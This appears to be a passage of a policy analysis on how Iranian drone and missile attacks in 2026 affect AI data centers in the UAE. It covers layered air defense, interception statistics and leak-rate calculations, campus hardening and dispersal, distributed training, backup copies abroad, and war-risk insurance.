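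Some evidence supported him. Brookfield confirmed that its partnership in Qatar would go ahead, and Ambassador Al Otaiba said that the UAE was "doubling down" on American technology. But officials who have staked their country's future on AI have an incentive to sound confident. Responsible Statecraft reports that the British data center company Pure DC paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion, that insurance has become much more expensive, and that investors want higher returns.

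Soliman compares the Gulf with Taiwan, where capital stayed and the chip industry grew stronger despite decades of Chinese threats. This shows that investors can tolerate a serious threat. But China has not bombed Taiwan's chip factories, while Iran has hit data centers in the Gulf, and months later Amazon's customers were still waiting for them to reopen. Soliman's other example, Ukraine's weapons industry, did grow under bombardment, but it had a local customer with an urgent need. An AI company serving users around the world can rent computers elsewhere.

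He also wrote that US attacks on Iran's power plants and Iranian retaliation against energy sites in the Gulf could undermine his case, because the region might lose some of the cheap electricity that attracts AI companies. In May that had not happened on the scale he feared. In July both sides attacked power infrastructure. The known damage does not show that the Gulf has lost its energy advantage, but the risk is harder to dismiss than when he wrote.

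Since then, Iran seems to have affected American tenants more than Gulf investors. The UAE is still building, but by September OpenAI had no lease and Amazon was sending its customers elsewhere. Soliman had anticipated part of this, noting that American cloud companies answer to shareholders and that some were waiting to see how the war developed.

This split matters to the insurance argument, which requires America to have something to lose in the Gulf. If Gulf governments finance the buildings and own the chips while American companies wait, the host states carry most of the risk and Washington has less reason to defend the sites. Gulf funds were also discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. That investment would give the funds a stake in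 OpenAI, but it would not by itself put more American property in Abu Dhabi.

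## The air defense of the UAE in 2026

American companies, troops and assurances did not stop Iran from firing at the UAE, so in 2026 the country relied mainly on air defense crews to protect its buildings. About 80 percent of what Iran fired was drones, according to *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (Fainberg and Fadlon, 2026), an analysis from Tel Aviv University. Most of the rest was ballistic missiles. Drones and ballistic missiles take different equipment to stop, which is one reason the UAE built its defenses in layers.

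### One ballistic missile

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in roughly the first minute and then coasts in an arc. A flight of 300 to 700 kilometers takes about four to six minutes. Satellites can detect the heat of the launch, and ground radar finds the missile as it climbs. Once the engine stops, a computer can calculate within seconds roughly where the missile will land. If it will land in open water, air defense crews can hold their fire and save their interceptors.

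If the missile is heading for something the defenders want to protect, THAAD tries to intercept it first, at an altitude of about 40 to 150 kilometers. Its interceptor destroys the missile by crashing into it rather than exploding nearby, a method called hit-to-kill, as ORF Middle East, a research institute, explains. A missile that survives comes within reach of the Patriots at about 20 to 40 kilometers. It is then half a minute or less from the ground, so a Patriot crew may have to fire before anyone is sure that THAAD has missed.

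The South Korean Cheongung-II forms the layer below the Patriots and works at about 10 to 25 kilometers. The UAE's first two Cheongung-II systems fired more than 60 missiles and hit about 96 percent of the time, according to South Korean sources cited by the defense publisher Janes (2026).

### One slow drone

A Shahed drone flies at about 180 kilometers an hour, so it takes about 80 minutes to cover 250 kilometers. That gives defenders plenty of time if they can find it, but its small engine gives off little heat for satellites to detect, and it can fly below the horizon of ground radars. A radar on a 10-meter mast can't detect a drone flying at 50 meters until it is about 42 kilometers away, which leaves 14 minutes. A radar on an aircraft at 10,000 meters has a horizon of about 440 kilometers for the same drone, though a small drone may be too faint to detect at that distance.

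Fighter jets form the outer layer of the UAE's air defense, according to The National (2026). The UAE used F-16s and Mirages against drones and cruise missiles, and sent Apache helicopters to hunt Shahed drones. A drone that gets past the aircraft may face medium-range missiles such as the Israeli Barak-8 and Spyder, and then the Russian Pantsir, which combines missiles with cannon. The innermost layer is SkyKnight, an Emirati missile system with a range of up to 10 kilometers. It can track 80 targets at once and launch up to five missiles a second, according to *UAE Air Defense Network Stands Against Iranian Fire* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS.

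An attacking weapon has to get past only some of the six layers of air defense that TRENDS describes, although TRENDS presents each layer as a backup for the one above it. THAAD can't hit a drone flying at 50 meters, for example, and SkyKnight isn't built to stop a ballistic missile. A drone faces perhaps three layers, and only if its route passes them.

The equipment also comes from five countries. Fainberg and Fadlon point out that systems from different suppliers may use different data links and command software. If two crews don't share the same picture of the sky, they may both fire at one drone while another gets past, or mistake a friendly jet for an enemy.

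### Who helped

Early in the war, Israel sent the UAE an Iron Dome battery, which shoots down rockets, drones and short-range missiles, and several dozen soldiers to operate it, according to Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026). Israel had never sent an Iron Dome battery to another country before. An Israeli official said the battery had intercepted dozens of Iranian missiles. Israeli aircraft also bombed short-range missiles in southern Iran before Iran could fire them at the Gulf. Two other Israeli air defense systems, Barak and Spyder, had reportedly arrived after the Houthi attacks of 2022, according to RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties*.

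The United States had sold the UAE its THAAD and Patriot systems, and in March 2026 it approved an emergency package worth $8.46 billion that included THAAD, anti-drone systems and air-to-air munitions. France flew Rafale fighters from Al Dhafra. It first said they were protecting its own bases, according to Al-Monitor's *France deploys jets over UAE to protect its military bases* (2026), but its foreign minister later said they had stopped drones aimed at the UAE, Dawn reported. Britain's defense minister told Parliament that the country was flying defensive patrols in support of the UAE by March 9, according to Space War.

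Australia sent an E-7A Wedgetail, an aircraft with a long-range radar, for an initial four weeks and promised AMRAAM air-to-air missiles (Prime Minister of Australia, *Australia to provide defensive military assistance to Gulf*). The missiles were for Emirati F-16s (Military Times, *Australia deploys early warning aircraft to the Middle East amid Iran attacks*, 2026). Ukraine, which has years of experience with Shahed drones, sent 201 military advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. An Emirati official also thanked Italy, but Axios did not report what Italy had supplied.

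There is no public sign that any of these forces had orders to protect data centers. French jets defending Al Dhafra would have done little to protect an Amazon data center in Dubai.

### What the defense ministry counted

On May 10 the Emirati defense ministry said its air defenses had engaged 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones since the attacks began, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems engage 2 UAVs launched from Iran on Sunday* (2026). All but 26 of these missiles and drones came before the April ceasefire took hold.

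The ministry does not appear to have published a new running total since then, although the attacks continued. On May 17 its crews shot down two of three drones that came from the west, and the third hit a generator at the Barakah nuclear plant. The crews stopped six more drones over the next two days, according to Aletihad. Pavithran reports in *Iranian missiles targeted maritime navigation, fell into sea; no land impact* that the ministry detected two Iranian ballistic missiles on August 18 and that both fell into the sea.

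Until March 10 the ministry reported how many weapons it had detected, how many it had destroyed, and where the others had come down. It then stopped giving this breakdown and began counting weapons "engaged", according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. That count may include weapons that were fired at but not destroyed, although many accounts treat the May totals as interceptions. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of weapons got through in the later weeks.

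Even the early statements contain inconsistent figures. On March 1 the ministry said it had intercepted 541 drones so far, according to Sharjah24's *UAE air defences intercept 165 missiles, 541 drones* (2026). But its figures for the first two days show 506 intercepted and 35 that got through, which add up to 541, so that must be the number detected. The next day it announced 148 more interceptions, but its running total of interceptions rose by only 139.

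By March 10, the UAE had detected 262 ballistic missiles and destroyed 241, while 19 had fallen into the sea and two had hit land. The success rate was 92 percent if the crews tried to stop the 19 that fell into the sea and missed, or 99 percent if they let them fall. Many more drones than missiles got through, with 90 of 1,475 coming down in the UAE by the same date.

### Twenty drones against one site

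The ministry's March 2 statement suits a worked example because it presumably includes the drones that hit Amazon's two buildings. By that evening the ministry had detected 689 drones and intercepted 645, and the other 44 had landed in the UAE, according to Aletihad. The leak rate was 44 ÷ 689, or about 6.4 percent.

The invented example in the simple model assumed a leak rate of 5 percent. At the rate of March 2, and if each drone's fate is again independent, the chance that at least one of 20 drones aimed at a data center arrives is

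1 − 0.936²⁰ ≈ 0.73

A defense that stops nearly 94 percent of drones would thus let at least one reach the site about three times in four. On average 1.3 drones would get through, and the chance of two or more is about 37 percent. With B still at 100 and C at 250, Iran would attack unless it thought the chance of retaliation was above 0.29. To cut the chance of a hit to 10 percent, the defenders could let through only about 0.5 percent of drones, or one in 200.

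The leak rate also varied from day to day. The table uses the increases between the ministry's running totals, except for March 10, for which the ministry gave a daily figure.

| Date (2026) | Drones detected | Intercepted | Got through | Leak rate | Chance that at least one of 20 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 209 | 195 | 14 | 6.7% | 75% |
| March 1 | 332 | 311 | 21 | 6.3% | 73% |
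| March 2 | 148 | 139 | 9 | 6.1% | 71% |
| March 3 | 123 | 110 | 13 | 10.6% | 89% |
| March 10 | 35 | 26 | 9 | 25.7% | Over 99% |

Nine of the 35 drones on March 10 got through. At the rate of the first three days, about two would have, and the difference is too large to be chance. Iran may have found a gap in the radar coverage that day, or sent several drones to the same place at once.

### What the calculation leaves out

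Some of the drones that landed in the UAE may have hit only desert, and crews may have ignored some because they threatened nothing. According to Binnie, some of the 14 that got through on the first day fell into the sea. The leak rate for drones on course to hit something was therefore probably below 6.4 percent. But on March 1, the ministry said, all 21 that got through struck civilian targets. The figures omit any drone that nobody detected, which makes the defense look better than it was.

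The drones in one attack are also not fully independent. If a radar is switched off or faces the wrong way, as at Abqaiq, all 20 may get through, while a crew that is ready may stop every one. In the extreme case, either all 20 get through or none do. A leak rate of 6.4 percent would then mean that each attack had only a 6.4 percent chance of reaching the site, but the site would have to survive 20 hits if it did.

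A large enough attack can also overwhelm a defense, because a launcher holds a limited number of missiles and takes time to reload. If the crews around a site can stop at most 15 drones in the time available and 20 arrive together, at least five will get through. Most of the drones in the ministry's figures were probably spread over many targets, so the share that gets through in a concentrated attack on one campus could be much higher.

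The ministry counts a drone as intercepted even if its wreckage injures or kills someone. On March 3 its spokesman attributed three deaths and 68 minor injuries to interceptions, according to Aletihad. A falling engine or unexploded warhead could badly damage a data center's chillers and transformers, which stand in the open. Air defense crews therefore need to hit drones well before they reach the site.

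A national average also hides large differences between sites. A drone aimed at Al Dhafra was probably less likely to get through than one aimed at an Amazon building. But even at Barakah, presumably among the best-protected civilian sites in the country, one of the three drones on May 17 hit a generator outside the inner perimeter.

All this assumes that the ministry reported its numbers honestly. Fainberg and Fadlon warn that censorship makes them hard to verify, and police in Dubai and Abu Dhabi arrested dozens of people who had filmed attacks or shared footage.

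### The price of an interception

Most prewar estimates put the cost of a Shahed between $20,000 and $50,000, and the table uses $35,000. The THAAD price comes from The National in March 2026, and the other prices are rough prewar figures.

| Interceptor | Approximate price | Price as of | Suited to | Shaheds for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | $12 million | March 2026 | Ballistic missiles | 340 |
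| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $4 million | 2025 | Ballistic and cruise missiles | 115 |
| AMRAAM, fired from a jet | $1 million | 2024 | Drones, cruise missiles, aircraft | 30 |
| Iron Dome's Tamir | $50,000 | 2024 | Rockets, drones | 1.4 |
| Laser-guided rocket | $30,000 | 2025 | Drones | 0.9 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 | 2025 | Drones | 0.1 |

THAAD cannot be used against Shaheds, so it is fairer to compare a Shahed's price with that of an AMRAAM than with that of a THAAD interceptor, as people often do. If the UAE had fired one AMRAAM at each of the 2,265 drones, it would have spent about $2.3 billion to stop about $80 million worth of drones. It must have spent less, because it also used cannon and cheaper missiles, but it would still have spent more than Iran.

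For a rich country, the value of what an interceptor protects matters more than the price of the weapon it destroys. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE at $7.6 billion, so a million-dollar interceptor is worth firing if it saves even one hall full of chips. The number of interceptors that exist is a harder limit than their cost.

Air defense crews commonly fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, which would come to about 1,100 for the 551 missiles. Fainberg and Fadlon list Emirati orders for 512 Patriot PAC-3 interceptors in 2017 and 2019, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, made only a little over 600 of the latest version in 2025 for all its customers. THAAD, Cheongung-II, older Patriot orders and partner forces will have covered part of the need, and crews may have ignored missiles heading for the sea. Even so, the UAE can't have had many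 interceptors to spare.

The UAE's interceptor stocks are secret, but it evidently wanted more. In March, an Emirati C-17 transport plane flew to Daegu, South Korea, to fetch missiles for the UAE's Cheongung-II batteries. According to Janes, the UAE later sent aircraft for another Cheongung-II system instead of waiting for a ship to get through the Strait of Hormuz. Australia also supplied AMRAAM missiles on request.

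No weapon is confirmed to have hit the UAE because a crew had run out of interceptors. But Iran could keep depleting the stocks. After the first two days, it fired an average of 9.3 ballistic missiles a day until March 17, by Binnie's count, with no clear decline. Fainberg and Fadlon think that Iran's drone swarms were meant more to use up expensive interceptors than to break through. If they are right, Iran partly achieved its aim whenever the UAE shot down a drone with an AMRAAM.

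### Cheaper interceptors and jamming

In October, the United States approved $1 billion of rocket guidance systems for the UAE, which should help against drones. Such systems turn an ordinary rocket into a guided one that costs about as much as a Shahed, and American jets have used them against Houthi drones. A jet can carry far more of these rockets than AMRAAMs, so it can fight longer before it has to land. But its pilot must fly fairly close to each drone, which takes time when dozens arrive together.

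Ukraine uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each and ram or explode next to a Shahed. They are the only item in the table that costs much less than its target. Crews need training and good radar data to get the drones into the right place, and Ukrainian advisers can help with both. Cannon shells are cheap too, but a gun reaches only a few kilometers, so it protects only a small area.

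Lasers use electricity instead of missiles to shoot down drones. The Financial Times reported in May that Israel had sent the UAE a version of its Iron Beam laser, but the American ambassador to Israel confirmed only the Iron Dome deployment, not the laser. A video filmed from an airliner later that month showed what looked like a Chinese 30-kilowatt laser at an airport, according to Binnie. A laser has to hold its beam on one drone for several seconds before moving to the next, and the dust and humidity common in the Gulf weaken the beam.

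A Shahed drone usually navigates by satellite signals, which are so faint at ground level that a jammer near the target can drown them out. Spoofing, a more elaborate method, sends false signals that lead the drone somewhere else. Neither method uses up interceptors. But a jammed Shahed can keep flying on its internal sensors, drifting slowly off course, and some versions have antennas that resist jamming. A drift of 100 meters might save a transformer, but a drone aimed at the middle of a long data hall could still hit the building. Jamming can also disrupt airliners' navigation, and a diverted drone could cause damage where it comes down.

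### Which sites come first

No government has published a list of the places that air defense crews in the UAE protect first, but American military doctrine suggests how commanders would draw one up. They rank assets by how much they matter, how easily an enemy could damage them, how fast they would recover and how likely an attack is. They then assign air defense batteries down the ranking until none are left. Assets below that point are protected only if they happen to be near a defended one.

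Emirati commanders presumably decide where Emirati batteries go, while partner forces answer to their own governments. The UAE can ask the United States or France to cover a data center, but it can't order their crews to do so. France said its jets were there to secure its own bases, which suggests that a foreign government would protect its own bases first.

An air base would probably be defended first, because losing its jets and radars would weaken the defense of everything else. Iran seems to understand this, as its army said in November that drones had targeted Patriot systems at an air base in Kuwait, according to Al-Monitor. A desalination plant also has a strong claim, since people would run short of drinking water within days of losing it. An airport has thousands of people inside, though it can divert flights, as Dubai did after a drone set fire to a fuel tank on March 16.

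A data center has few people inside, and its customers may be able to move to another region, so it is a lower priority for air defense. Its priority should rise because Amazon's long outage shows that a data center can recover very slowly, and because Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name. But it would still be hard to justify moving an air defense battery from a water plant to protect a working data center, let alone a half-built campus with no chips running.

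Politics could change which sites the government defends first. The national security adviser controls G42, which gives the campus a powerful advocate that Amazon lacks.

### A defense for one campus

If the 10 square miles of the Abu Dhabi campus formed a square, each side would be about 5 kilometers long. A SkyKnight launcher in the middle has a range of 10 kilometers, so it could reach about 6 kilometers beyond the corners. A Shahed drone covers that distance in about two minutes. A single launcher could protect the whole campus against a few drones, but 20 arriving together might overwhelm it. The campus would need several launchers, and guns along the 20-kilometer perimeter to shoot at any drones that got past them.

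These local defenses would not have to be perfect. If the national defenses let through 6.4 percent of drones and a local layer stopped 92 percent of those, about 0.5 percent would get through both. The chance that at least one of 20 drones arrived would fall from 73 percent to roughly 10 percent. But this requires the two layers to fail independently. If both depend on the same radar and it misses the drones, both fail.

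The campus would need its own radars on masts, facing every direction, because the drones that attacked Barakah came from the west, not from across the Gulf. It would also need a link to the national network and to any radar aircraft overhead, so that its crews didn't fire at friendly jets or airliners. Keeping each post ready to fire around the clock takes four or five crews. The UAE has limited military personnel, as RUSI notes, and a single Iron Dome battery needed several dozen Israeli soldiers. Firing twice at each of 20 drones would use 40 missiles, and Iran could attack again the same night.

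Short-range weapons would not stop a ballistic missile. The campus would depend on THAAD and Patriot batteries guarding other places, such as Al Dhafra, because the UAE would be unlikely to assign a battery to a single commercial site.

Air defenses can also attract attacks. A missile launcher is a military objective even if the data halls around it are not, so Iran could lawfully aim at a launcher on the campus unless it expected excessive damage to civilians. The UAE could reduce that risk by placing the launchers a few kilometers outside the campus, still within range to defend the halls.

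## The revised plan for the Abu Dhabi campus

Even good air defense lets some drones through, so the UAE has also begun to reconsider building its data centers in one place. In September 2026, Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the 5-gigawatt project, announced in 2025 as a single 10-square-mile campus, would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Four of the six people Reuters spoke to described this change.

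Officials were also considering building some of the data centers underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design included interceptors and jamming equipment. Another expected it to include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

The first phase will go ahead at its current site near Al Dhafra Air Base, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Construction was well under way before the war, so it is presumably too late to bury the buildings. The redesign therefore matters mostly for the other 4 gigawatts.

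G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review". This is consistent with the report, because G42 could keep the first 200 megawatts on schedule while revising its plans for the rest.

Khazna had said much the same a few days before the Reuters report, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. It still planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter and had seen no drop in customer demand. The project had reportedly stopped using the name Stargate for its first phase.

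Little news of the redesign has appeared since. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts. Neither G42 nor the Emirati government appears to have published a new master plan, and Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

The rethink goes beyond AI. Dubai's new airport may also go partly underground, according to Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

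### Concrete

Thick reinforced walls stop fragments and absorb the blast of a near miss. They would have helped in Bahrain in March, when a drone came down near an Amazon data center and damaged it, and they would help against debris from interceptions. A direct hit is harder to stop because a data hall has a wide, light roof. Strengthening the roof means adding columns and bigger foundations, which is much easier before construction starts. At an industry conference in November, officials and technology leaders argued for coordinating power, security and system design from the start, according to TradeArabia's *UAE's AI build-out 'depends on a united approach to power, security'* (2026).

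Stronger outer walls don't protect the chillers and transformers outside them. They also don't address much of what went wrong at Amazon, where water from firefighting ruined equipment and the fire department cut the power. Fire walls between halls, good drains and separate electrical feeds might save more chips for the money, since firefighters could then isolate one hall and leave the others running.

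There are no published costs for hardening the campus, but Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Stargate UAE comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt. If walls and roofs account for 3 percent of that, or $1.1 billion, making them three times as expensive would add $2.3 billion, or 6 percent of the total. The 3 percent is a guess, but the shell of an AI data center is cheap compared with its contents. Delay may therefore be a bigger objection than cost, because chips lose value quickly and a company that waits a year for a stronger building loses a year of computing.

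### Underground halls

A few meters of earth over a reinforced roof should stop a Shahed drone, which usually carries about 50 kilograms of explosive. Iran's larger ballistic missiles carry half a ton or more and arrive at several times the speed of sound, so the cover has to be deeper to protect against them. A hall well inside a mountain would be out of reach of any weapon Iran is known to have. When the United States attacked Iran's mountain enrichment plant at Fordow in 2025, it used 13-ton bombs that only its heaviest stealth bombers can carry.

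The equipment that releases the heat into the air still has to stand at the surface. The operator of a 500-megawatt site could store cold water underground for emergencies. If the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through the halls, the site would need about 43,000 cubic meters, or 17 Olympic swimming pools, for each hour of cooling. An hour's supply would be enough for an orderly shutdown but wouldn't keep the site running through a repair.

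The buried halls also need power lines and fiber from outside. An operator can put transformers in an underground vault, as some cities do, but the transmission lines feeding them would remain exposed. An attacker who wanted to cause an outage could therefore target the surface equipment instead of the halls, and that equipment would also be visible in satellite images.

Burial is better at saving the chips than at keeping them running. In the simple model, it greatly lowers B, the value of a successful attack, for an attacker who wants to destroy American technology, but much less for one who wants to stop banking apps from working.

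The UAE is mostly flat, with mountains in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Parts of Ras Al Khaimah are only about 100 kilometers from Iran, so a Shahed drone could reach them in little more than half an hour. Fujairah has the advantage of cable landing stations outside the Strait of Hormuz. Other countries have put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, but most of those are far smaller than 500 megawatts, and the UAE would probably have to dig its own.

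Moving military data into mountains would also separate it from the commercial halls, which would weaken any legal case for attacking the halls. The mountain site would be a military objective, but it would also be the hardest site to damage.

### Spare power and cooling

Spare equipment shortens the outage after a strike, though it doesn't prevent the strike. If a site needs 40 chillers and has 50, it can lose ten and keep running, as long as the spares don't stand in the same row or depend on the same pipes. New transformers can take years to arrive, so spares could be kept in a warehouse many kilometers away.

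Diesel generators might carry the campus through a short blackout, but running them for weeks during a war would be very hard, especially if Iran was also hitting fuel depots. A 500-megawatt site would burn about 3 million liters of diesel a day, roughly 100 tanker trucks' worth. If Iran damaged other power plants, the grid couldn't easily spare the power either, because at full size the AI project could use as much electricity as a quarter of current Emirati demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

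Replacing lost chips may have become easier. The Trump administration relaxed its export rules in 2026 so that certain companies, including G42, can buy advanced chips without seeking US approval for each purchase, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. G42 would still have to compete for those chips with AI companies around the world.

The interceptors and jammers in the new design have the same strengths and limits as Emirati air defense generally. A jammer on the campus could also disrupt the satellite signals that many data centers use to set their clocks, so the operator would need another source of accurate time.

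### One campus or ten sites

Dispersal is the biggest change to the plan. If the UAE built ten 500-megawatt sites instead of one 5-gigawatt site, each would be worth about $19 billion at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, and all ten about $190 billion.

The table is based on the pessimistic assumption that a single hit stops a whole site. It uses the national air defense's leak rate from early March, 6.4 percent, and also shows the effect of adding local defenses that stop 92 percent of the drones that get through. Iran is assumed to divide its drones evenly among the sites, which does the most damage on average.

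| Layout | Places to defend locally | Average loss from 20 drones | Average loss from 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus, national defense only | 0 | 3.7 GW | 5.0 GW |
| One campus with local defense | 1 | 0.5 GW | 3.2 GW |
| Ten sites, national defense only | 0 | 0.6 GW | 3.7 GW |
| Ten sites, each with local defense | 10 | 0.05 GW | 0.5 GW |

Against 20 drones, splitting the campus into ten sites protects it about as well as a strong local defense. Doing both protects it much better, but requires ten sets of launchers, radars and crews. The total perimeter also grows, from about 20 kilometers for a single square campus to about 64 for ten square sites with the same total area. If the UAE could afford local defenses at only two of the ten sites, Iran could attack the other eight.

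Dispersal looks worse if a hit destroys only one hall. With 20 drones, an average of 1.3 would get past the national defense and destroy one hall each, wherever the halls stood. Dispersal helps only to the extent that the buildings on a campus share a substation, cooling plant, cables or fire department. Amazon's experience suggests that they may depend on each other quite heavily. But G42 could get part of the benefit on one campus by giving each group of halls its own power and cooling.

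Dispersal also doesn't reduce the chance of a hit that makes the news. Without local defenses, 20 drones have the same 73 percent chance of scoring at least one hit whether Iran sends them all to one campus or two to each of ten sites. If Iran mainly wants to frighten investors, a hit on any of the ten might be enough. With ten sites, the UAE would have to pay for ten grid connections, and some of the sites might be closer to where people live.

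### Training across several sites

Splitting the campus makes it harder to train the largest models, because the chips exchange results many times within each step of the calculation, and sending those results across the country would slow every step. A signal in optical fiber takes more than a millisecond to travel 250 kilometers, while a signal between neighboring chips can arrive in millionths of a second.

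Engineers can get around this by giving each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. The sites then need to combine their adjustments only once per step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, those adjustments come to 2 terabytes. A link carrying 1 terabit per second would take 16 seconds to send them, and one carrying 10 terabits per second would take 1.6. If a step takes ten seconds of computing, the slower link more than doubles the training time, unless the chips can compute while they wait. The faster one adds at most 16 percent. (Averaging the results of ten sites takes somewhat more traffic than this.)

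Companies already split AI training across data centers. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several in 2023, and Microsoft has linked AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with its own fiber. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on eight groups of chips that worked separately for long stretches and exchanged 500 times less data than usual. The resulting models were as good as normally trained ones but tiny by current standards.

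A training run spread over ten sites is also easier to interrupt. If each site has a 1 percent chance of going down on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent, so the run would pause nearly ten times as often as on a single campus. The fiber between the sites would be another target. But after each pause, engineers could drop the lost site and continue with nine tenths of the chips, whereas one severe hit on a single campus might end the run.

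Most customers wouldn't need all ten sites. With the chips Epoch AI expects at Stargate UAE, a 500-megawatt site would have the computing power of about a million H100s, five times as much as Google's Omaha site. A company could train a very large model at a single site of that size.

Inference is much easier to spread across sites, since any site with a copy of the model can answer requests. If one site goes down, its users may get slower service, or no service at busy hours if the other sites were already full.

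### Copies abroad

Keeping a copy of a model outside the Gulf is probably the cheapest protection. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit link can send in less than half an hour. Checkpoints of unfinished models are larger because they include the information needed to resume training, but sending one abroad every few hours would still cost very little compared with the chips. However, each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

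The copy needs chips to run on, and spare chips are expensive. Amazon had room in other regions, and most of its Bahrain customers moved to them after the first damage in Bahrain, according to *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* (Dalatey, 2026). A company with several gigawatts of AI computing in the Gulf would struggle to find that much idle capacity anywhere.

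Some customers have been looking for alternatives. Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, according to Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, the AGSI proposal to treat AI sites and their supporting systems as critical infrastructure. These inquiries may not become contracts, but 500 megawatts is the capacity of one site in the ten-site example.

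Atalan wants the Gulf states to back each other up, so that capacity in Saudi Arabia or Qatar could keep services going if Iran hit the UAE. He suggests starting with joint drills and shared rules for classifying data. Shared rules would be useful because data residency laws stopped some customers from moving in March. But Iran attacked all six Gulf states in the same war, so a backup in Qatar would help much less in a war with Iran than after a fire or a local blackout.

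His other suggestion, which suits that danger better, is that Gulf sovereign wealth funds build backup capacity in places such as India, Singapore, Turkey, Europe and the United States. The funds have the money, and the sites could earn income in peacetime. The funds should avoid other war zones, since armies have also attacked data centers in Russia and Ukraine (Hall, 2026, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*).

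### Which work to do where

In August 2026 Brookings, with funding from Google's charitable arm, began a nine-month project on which AI work can safely run in which countries. The project's first paper mostly sets out questions, but it proposes judging a site by who operates it, what work it does and how closely the host country's aims match Washington's.

The paper treats research on new models as especially sensitive, including both training and the inference that researchers run for experiments. This work doesn't need to be near users much, so a company loses little by doing it elsewhere. Inference for customers benefits from being close to them. For the Gulf, this suggests a division like the following.

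| Work | Need to be in the Gulf | If the site is hit | Sensible place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Little | The run stops, and a spare cluster is hard to find | The United States or a treaty ally |
| Research on new models | Little | Experiments are delayed | The same |
| Inference for users in the Gulf and South Asia | Faster responses | Requests go elsewhere and take longer | The Gulf, with spare capacity abroad |
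| Government and bank data | Often required by law | Services stop unless there is another copy | Several sites in the UAE, with an agreed emergency copy abroad |
| Emirati military work | Strong | Military operations may suffer | Separate, deeply buried sites |

It is uncertain whether inference alone could use all 5 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency thinks AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference, but Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear in a 2025 study. An American company that did only inference in Abu Dhabi would still have to put a copy of its model there. It could reduce the risk of theft by sending an older or smaller model, but Emirati customers were promised the most advanced ones.

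Brookings says that reinforced buildings, underground construction, jamming and air defense are available but costly, and may not reliably protect a site against sustained drone swarms or damage to its power supply. It also points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the chips. The UAE can keep a promise not to seize them or let China use them, but it can't control whether Iran fires at them.

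Under Atalan's classification, AI campuses that stay in the Gulf, along with their cables and power systems, would be subject to national risk assessments, security standards, emergency plans and incident-reporting rules, much as ports and airports are. The reporting rules could be the most valuable, because Amazon released very little about the March strikes beyond its status page, and other operators would benefit from knowing exactly which walls, pumps and switches failed.

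### Who pays for the damage

Most commercial property policies exclude damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The American law firm Bracewell (2026) argued in March that owners in Gulf states not party to the war might still have a credible claim. That argument is probably weaker now, because the exclusion as quoted depends on what the attacker did, the UN Security Council has called Iran's strikes "armed attacks", and the UAE reportedly bombed Iran in April.

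An owner who wants reliable cover has to buy it separately, as war-risk, political violence or sabotage and terrorism insurance, according to Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*. The war raised the annual price of a $100 million policy in the Middle East from $250,000 to $5 million by early April, according to figures from the insurance broker Aon in Hoffman's *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026). The new price is 5 percent of the insured value, so an insurer would break even, before expenses, if it expected to pay out the full amount once in 20 years.

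The shortage of insurance is a bigger problem than its price. Before the war, a developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single data center. By April, Aon thought the maximum was probably $100 million. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi cost an estimated $7.6 billion, so a policy of that size would cover about 1.3 percent of a total loss. The maximum may have changed since April, but the return of fighting in July is unlikely to have raised it.

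War is the main obstacle to insuring the campus, since insurers will cover far more against other dangers. They can offer up to $15 billion of such cover for a large data center, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). Even that is less than half the estimated cost of the full 1-gigawatt cluster. Up to half the value of the largest campuses may be uninsured even in peaceful countries, according to Rosanes's *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (2026).

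Dispersal might help a little, because if the limit applies to each property, ten sites could get $1 billion of war cover between them. But insurers worry about many losses at once, and a single Iranian attack could hit several sites. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broker Howden found war and other risks clustering in ways that individual insurance programs miss. An insurer that accounted for this clustering would treat the ten sites as one risk.

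The operator would also need insurance for its own losses from damage to other people's property, for example if Iran hit a power plant and the data center lost power. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) expects disputes over which suppliers count under such a policy and how directly they must serve the site. It also warns that insurers may refuse to cover a cyberattack because of an unproven allegation that a state was behind it.

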